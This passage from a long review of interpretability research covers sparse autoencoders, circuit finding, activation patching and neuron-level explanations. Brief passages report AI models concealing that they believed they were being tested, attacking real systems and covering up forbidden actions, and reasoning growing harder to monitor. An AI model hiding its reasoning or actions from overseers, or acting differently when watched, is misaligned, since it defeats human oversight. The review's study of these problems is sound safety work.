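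Mahale combined options from published tools, such as different ways to ablate a component or score a circuit, into 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential option, reduced the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers were responsible, the disagreement fell to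 27%, against 38% for random circuits.

Many of these circuits were poor explanations. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of them had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. If each test is a choice between two names, as is usual for this task, 51% is about chance. Some of the disagreement is therefore between circuits that don't work, whereas every circuit Méloux and colleagues counted gave the right answers. Mahale's results are good evidence that the options an analyst chooses can determine what a circuit-finding tool reports, at least for one model and one task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations.

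### Several maps of one territory

Another reply is that a description doesn't have to be unique to be correct. A road map and a geological map of the same country can both be accurate because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs, which they see as useful ways to divide up activation space rather than lists of the features a model truly uses.

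*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. The analyst has to choose the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. Once these are fixed, though, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter. If several tie, the analyst should report all of them.

The comparison with maps works only when the descriptions don't contradict each other. In the network with two pathways, A and B are each enough to produce the output, so it is false that the output depends on A alone. Someone who believed that it did might delete A to stop an unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour would continue through B.

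Two SAE dictionaries can contain different latents for the same model and both be accurate. But an analyst would need a complete catalogue to rule out deception, and neither dictionary is one. A larger dictionary, or one trained with a different seed, might contain a latent for deception that both lack.

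## How a description is tested, and why tests mislead

Nobody has the correct description of a large model, so researchers test their descriptions indirectly. They can run a method on a network with nothing to find, plant a known answer in artificial data, change the network's activations and watch the output, or see whether the description helps with a practical task, but a bad description can pass any of these tests.

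### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar control, and that a network with random weights is a simple one. In its example, a probe could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of an untrained BERT. This is possible because random weights still give "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, which a probe can learn to tell apart.

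Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. A Llama model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and graded the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, SAEs for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained originals, and explained variance was often similar. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

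The high scores may be correct. A random transformer gives the word "cat" the same starting vector every time, and traces of that vector survive through the layers. An SAE can learn a latent for those traces, and the label "the word cat" will then be accurate. But the latent only gives information about the text, so it doesn't show what the model learned in training.

A different measurement did separate the trained models from the random copies. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which measures how widely that activity is spread. It is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random copies. The trained models' SAEs had therefore captured something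 extra that the average interpretability score didn't reflect.

The control also works better on some kinds of data than others. Heap and colleagues cite earlier chess research in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork depends on several pieces at once, so it doesn't appear in a random network simply because of structure in the input.

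Comparison with a fully randomised network is an easy test to pass, since a trained network should differ from noise in many ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers, or using a copy of the network from partway through training. For example, a latent that already exists halfway through training can't explain an ability the model acquired later.

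### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. If the usual scores measure how much an SAE has learned about a model, they should fall sharply when it isn't allowed to learn. Most of the experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. There were three baselines:

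- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent fires.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires are random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

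Korznikov and colleagues compared them with fully trained SAEs on four tests. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language its people speak.

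| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Fully frozen decoder or encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | much lower for the frozen encoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.63 |

The figures come from more than one type of SAE and level of sparsity, so small differences between columns mean little. Except in sparse probing, the scores closest to those of trained SAEs apparently come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r has the form

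0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u, so the latent can have a similarity of 0.6 with nearly any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE also has a fully trained encoder. It may score well because the tests are lenient, or because it has learned much of what an ordinary SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues saw that the directions in ordinary SAEs also stay near their random starting points, which fits the second explanation and might be one reason why different seeds give different latents.

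The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner control, and they do clearly worse on two of the tests. The gap in causal editing is larger than the raw scores suggest. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully frozen SAEs improve on that baseline by only a third to three-fifths as much as a trained SAE does.

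Sparse probing is the worst of these tests. In one setting, an SAE with entirely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so a few will match almost any concept by luck. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, unless a random SAE of the same size scores lower.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE run the same baselines, which is easy to do.

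### Planted answers

Random controls can show that a score is too easy to get, but not whether a method finds the right units. To test that, researchers make artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. The data contained no noise, so the right description would have explained 100% of the variance.

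When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other popular types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, even though each explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were active in one of every 16 activations and others in only one of every 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

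Because the frequencies are so uneven, an SAE can miss many features and still score well. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK found exactly that 43%, the features it missed can't have caused much of its error. Most of the error must then have come from learned directions that only roughly matched the true features, or from an encoder that activated the wrong latents.

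It is unclear how far this result carries over to a real model. The artificial features were independent, whereas real features often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make the problem harder, but this isn't obvious, because their data may be unusually crowded. The compressed-sensing measure K ln(N/K) is about 102 for their 100-dimensional data. It is about 981 for an SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. If the SAE's numbers are close to the model's true ones, the artificial data are more than twice as crowded relative to their dimensions. SAEs did recover most of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data.

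The artificial data are also built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, which is disputed for circles, curves and onions. So an SAE that succeeds on such data might still fail on a language model. The failures are more informative, because one clear case refutes the idea that good reconstruction guarantees the right features. But the figure of 7% to 9% applies only to this dataset and is not an estimate of how many features SAEs find in Gemma.

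### Interventions and dormant pathways

Interventions seem to avoid these problems, since they test the real network directly. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, but replace some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part apparently carried the relevant information. To test a single direction v, they change only the activation's projection onto it:

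patched activation = x + (p′ − p)v,

where x is the original activation, p is its projection onto v, and p′ is the other activation's projection.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch like this can produce the expected output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), from the input x, then outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the third carries the signal. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

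Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either the first or the second value alone does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between them works perfectly. This patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first value and uses it to move the second value away from zero. An analyst who found this direction would probably conclude that the network stores x there.

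Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task that Mahale used, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction whose patch best produces a chosen change in the output. They used it to look for a direction that stores which name came first. In one MLP layer, patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but replacing the whole layer's activation slightly strengthened that preference. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

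A direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect after the same kind of correction. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time before the correction and 63% after.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will usually have an ineffective part too. In the copying network, they say, even the third value fails the test, because once they remove its ineffective part, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

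The result is 1.8 because removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't restore its length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third value passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because in this network the removal leaves the same effective part of both directions. So the test doesn't separate the two here, which supports the broader complaint. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels in the example are artificial, since rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles.

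The dispute over GPT-2 is about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues stress that the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that the other measure, the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right name, can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference would have dropped by half with no practical difference. In GPT-2, though, the model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a drop of 46.7% would leave the odds at roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect but seldom enough to change the answer.

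The stronger evidence for an illusion is that replacing the whole layer didn't have this effect. Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two directions that both carry the information and always cancel out. But Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be odd if all those layers computed something only to cancel it.

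### How often patches take another route

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range a model normally produces. Some experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. Leaving this range can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use.

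*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured the problem by planting such pathways. Liu and Chen added 24 hidden units to each of four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The units stayed at zero on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen switched the units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS searched for a direction in the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly through the planted pathways, except when the pathways were of a type designed to be especially hard to notice. On a second task, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in one of the larger models. DAS can select these pathways because it optimises only for the right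 output.

These cases did not look abnormal at the point of the patch. On the pronoun task, activations that worked through a planted pathway were closer to normal activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the model's decision with a small adjustment, while the model's own mechanism often requires a large one.

They had more success looking at later layers. After a patch worked, they reran the model but kept every later neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer collapsed, the patch had depended on abnormal activity.

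In unmodified models, for every model and task, at most 0.8% of standard interventions' successes failed this check by depending on abnormal activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that deliberately avoided the directions most likely to hold the real signal. About 30% of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen can't confirm that those successes used a wrong mechanism.

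In the altered models, the check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. So these results can't rule out that ordinary patches rely on unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still change a model's pronouns. But the patch alone doesn't show that the model stores gender in that direction, because that claim is about ordinary inputs.

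### Beating simple baselines

Another approach is to test whether a description is useful. If an SAE divides a model's activations into the right parts, those parts should make it easier to detect or change what the model is doing. The test has to compare the SAE with the best simple alternative, such as a linear probe, because an SAE takes much more compute to train.

In three sets of results from 2025, SAEs did not consistently beat simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on activations, under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. SAEs won on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, SAEs were uncompetitive at both tasks. Prompting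 was the best way to steer the model, and the difference between the average activations with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it. At Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to recognise harmful requests, including types missing from the training examples, and ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs.

These are fair tests of SAEs as detectors, but they favour the probe in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. An SAE learns its latents without labels, and its main attraction is that it might reveal something nobody had thought of. A probe's better performance at finding harmful requests doesn't show whether an SAE can make such discoveries.

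Newer tests of use come closer to measuring discovery. In one benchmark, an AI agent has to work out what is wrong with a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) beat the baselines, and sometimes succeeded without access to the data that had caused the misbehaviour. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA texts also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with other methods.

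The NLA results are good evidence of usefulness, but they also show that a description can be useful without being accurate. Most of the specific details in the Opus 4.6 NLA's texts were implausible, but an investigator can still follow up a hint that turns out to be right and discard the rest. The texts also contain no fixed set of units, so we can't infer from their success what the parts of a model's representation are.

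### Usefulness as the goal

Some researchers conclude that they should look for useful descriptions instead of the true units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view, in which an explanation is a simplified model of the network and is good if it helps people predict and control what the network does. Researchers then don't need to decide which dictionary is the real one. They also have a way to notice when they are wrong, which the search for true units has often lacked.

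Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team would ground its work in proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on today's models that stand in for important safety problems.

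Anthropic's team has made a comparable change. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise.

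Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

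These are good reasons to change what a team does this year, and the record of SAEs against simple baselines adds to them. But they don't imply that the older aim was mistaken. A test of usefulness covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include. A complete description of the model could, at least in principle, reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined, which a probe for harmful requests can't do. No current description is close to complete, so this is a reason to continue the research, not to trust its current results.

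Knowing the mechanism also helps people judge when a useful tool will stop working. A direction that changes a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway may work on every test prompt but fail after a little more training, and a user who has measured only its success rate would not know to expect this.

The poor results may also reflect the choice of units. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that reverse engineering is much more promising than the field came to believe, because researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of training a second model to untangle them. If he is right, the failure of SAEs to beat linear probes is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

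Building useful tools and finding a network's true units are compatible aims. If a tool works, that is a reason to look for the structure behind it. It would also be hard to believe that a proposed set of units was the true one if it never helped with anything.

### What scale adds

All these tests get harder as models grow. In a small network, Méloux and colleagues could check nearly every possible explanation. Researchers can train a behaviour into a large model, as in the auditing benchmark, but they then know only what the model does, not which parts of it are responsible. A behaviour planted this way may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident over a long training run.

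Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a monitor based on some description makes no mistakes on 10,000 test inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). For a system that handles 100 million requests a day, that could mean up to 30,000 mistakes daily. This estimate assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently during the test, in which case more test inputs of the same kind don't help.

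Training SAEs for a whole model also takes a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. All 26 layers would take about 312 hours, and repeating this with three seeds at five levels of sparsity would take about 4,700 hours. Each SAE has roughly 340 million weights, so a set for every layer would have 8.8 billion, more than three times as many as the model. Only a few organisations could afford to do the equivalent for frontier models.

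The errors also get worse when SAEs cover every layer, and tracing a computation through SAE latents requires SAEs at several layers at once. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into just one layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The Gemma SAE described earlier adds 0.11 nats to the model's loss. If 26 such SAEs each added the same amount, the loss would rise from 2.94 to 5.80, which is like going from choosing between about 19 equally likely tokens to choosing between about 330. This is a rough illustration, and the real total could be higher or lower because errors in one layer affect the next.

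Finally, there are too many latents for people to read. At one minute per latent, a dictionary of 10 million would take one person about 80 working years, so models both write and grade the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both jobs, on 200 of the 73,728 latents in each SAE, and Heap and colleagues used the same Llama model for both. This is reasonable for simple labels, on which people and models mostly agree. But when one model does both jobs, it may interpret a vague phrase as intended even if a person would not. If the latents of a stronger model represent something that neither the grader nor its human supervisors understand, the supervisors can't tell from a low score whether the latent is meaningless or the grader isn't capable enough.

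## The dispute over neurons

Neurons are the oldest candidate units for describing a network, and they automatically meet two of the criteria. A description in neurons is faithful, with no reconstruction error, because the network itself computes with them. Everyone who studies the same network also gets the same neurons, whereas SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. The dispute is about whether people can understand neurons and whether few enough of them matter on any one input.

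### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against neurons as the unit of description was a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who studied the network at the time, recalls that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had neurons from their one-layer model rated on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In another 2023 study, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, language models wrote explanations of neurons. By the study's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

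*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a simple alternative, principal components. These are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to understand.

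The evidence against "neurons" concerns more than one kind of object. The BERT neurons whose meaning seemed to change with the dataset were coordinates of a layer's final output. MLP neurons are a different case because they have a privileged basis.

Superposition seemed to explain all these observations. If it did, analysts couldn't understand a network by reading its neurons one at a time and would need a second model, such as an SAE.

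### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, which is easy to test. Without such a test, "V shape" is only one of several labels that fit the same pictures.

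Another example is the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in Inception v1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons, for later neurons to read back out. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no published circuit in which a feature is spread across unrelated neurons and then read back out.

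Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. He kept its size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer easy to interpret. This suggests that faults in the old architecture made the original neurons hard to interpret, and such faults might also explain the results for AlexNet.

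He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons when they are short of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one separate neurons for specific cars.

This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, though it relies on Cammarata's own judgment of what is easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to predict almost any text instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories.

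### Neuron poles and recursive generalization

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron. Many modern models use neurons that can output either sign. Such a neuron multiplies the incoming activation by two sets of weights to get two numbers, g (the gate) and u, and then outputs

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

The gate determines whether the neuron has much effect. If g is 3, the neuron outputs about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −5, the gate is almost closed and both outputs are within 0.07 of zero. A neuron may therefore have one function when its output is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative.

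In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles per neuron, or about 3.3 million poles in total. Between 66,000 and 131,000 of them would therefore not yet be understood.

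He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic, but following it through training shows how they are related.

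Under recursive generalization, unlike superposition, each new response is related to an earlier one. But the last response in such a chain can have little in common with the first, and "iy" and "do it yourself" are not one concept in any ordinary sense. A label that lets people predict when the neuron fires still has to include both. Recursive generalization is therefore better at explaining why a neuron has several responses than at settling whether it has only one.

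The 90% figure also depends on the analyst's thresholds, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weak activations also cover other voyages and technologies of the era, such as steam engines. Counting those activations increases the number of things the neuron responds to. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron arbitrary. About 97% of the strong activations he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He regards any single score as a rough guide and cares more about why the same neuron responds to different things.

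That reply depends heavily on the word "related", because people can find a connection between almost any two things if they look for one. A blind test would help, with judges rating pairs of responses from the same neuron and pairs from different neurons without knowing which were which. If they judged the pairs from different neurons to be related nearly as often, the 90% figure would mean little.

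### Silencing the weak activations

Another way to deal with weak activations is to remove them and measure the effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

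For comparison, the Gemma SAE described earlier raises its model's loss by 3.7% when it replaces the activations of a single layer. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates the advantage of using the network's own parts. The neurons that remain keep their exact values, so errors come only from the missing ones.

The result partly addresses the worry about weak activations, since most of them make little difference to predictions on average. But a 2.9% rise may include large errors on a few unusual tokens, and many weak activations can matter together even if each one matters little.

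Tigges and colleagues also changed how they decide what a neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

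### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- For detection, a judge used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- For simulation, a judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values back into the model after an ablation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
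- For written inputs, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least impressive of these, because random text is an easy comparison. For a latent about the offside rule, even a label as vague as "sport" could score 95%.

Simulation is a harder test. Measuring how much of the loss added by ablation it repairs has an advantage over the usual correlation score, because it weights mistakes by how much they affect the model. If an ablation adds 0.010 nats to the loss and the best available substitute would remove 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means that the description removes about 0.006. But the test covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show that the description predicts weak ones.

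Written inputs make up for this weakness because they expose descriptions that are too broad. They can fail to catch a description that covers only one of a neuron's modes, but detection can reveal the missing cases. Good results on both tests are therefore considerably better evidence than a list of top examples.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most older work labelled neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it provides some evidence from outside Goodfire.

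An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction. If its activation is a and its output vector is w, it adds a × w to the residual stream. The context determines the size and sign of a but not w, so an analyst can study w once and know the direction the neuron writes along on every input.

The difficulty is that w is a list of thousands of numbers, and later layers may transform it before it affects the output. To translate it into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced a few months earlier. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. If J is the average for a layer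 and U is the model's final map from the stream to token scores, then the neuron's effect on each token's score is roughly

U × J × w.

Suppose a stream has only two coordinates, and the final map uses the first as the score for "Mary" and the second as the score for "John". A neuron that writes (1, 0) seems to promote "Mary". But if later layers, on average, add three times the first coordinate to the second, (1, 0) becomes (1, 3) by the end, so the neuron promotes "John".

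Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", although the prompts look unrelated and an automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the vector to read is −w instead of w.

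This way of reading neurons also provides a test of superposition. If a neuron represented two unrelated features, such as cats and cars, its output should promote both at once, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs may therefore be doing something simple.

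The "John" neuron also shows a limit of this approach. The label "promotes the word John" describes what the neuron does, but a reader could not infer from it that the neuron fires on a question about password-cracking software.

The J-lens misses some effects too. It uses an average, so if a vector promotes "John" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the lens shows no effect. It also translates everything into tokens, so it works poorly for quantities that have no obvious word, such as the number of characters in a line. A neuron could write two things of this kind, and the lens would show neither. Anthropic's October 2026 update reported that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average. Its improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the ones that give poor readings.

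Shone and Dunlap answered two other objections to neurons. The first was that representations change from layer to layer, so a label in one layer would be useless in the next. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An analyst can therefore read the parts of a stored fact, but should expect to find them in several neurons.

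*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful in practice. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. That is a respectable result, since the neurons need no further training and SAEs have struggled with steering.

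### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she thinks that models close to full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. On this view, neurons could be mostly readable even if the model uses superposition in the residual stream.

One of her reasons is that the stream needs the compression much more than an MLP layer does, since an MLP layer has no similar bottleneck. All 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

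She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A neuron that reads from the stream already picks up interference from overlapping directions, and overlap among the neurons would add more. The network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Finally, she points to a method for splitting a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. One might expect the opposite if features outnumbered neurons, though a method that overlooks components would also give a low count.

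Linsefors presents this as her current belief, and it conflicts with how others describe the same layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic three months earlier, starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context.

Even if Linsefors is right, a neuron may still have more than one meaning. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular without lining up with individual neurons. For example, two features could be written across two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1). This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons, but each neuron still responds to both features. Linsefors's argument removes one reason to expect polysemantic neurons, but evidence that neurons are readable has to come from measurements.

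### How many neurons a model needs

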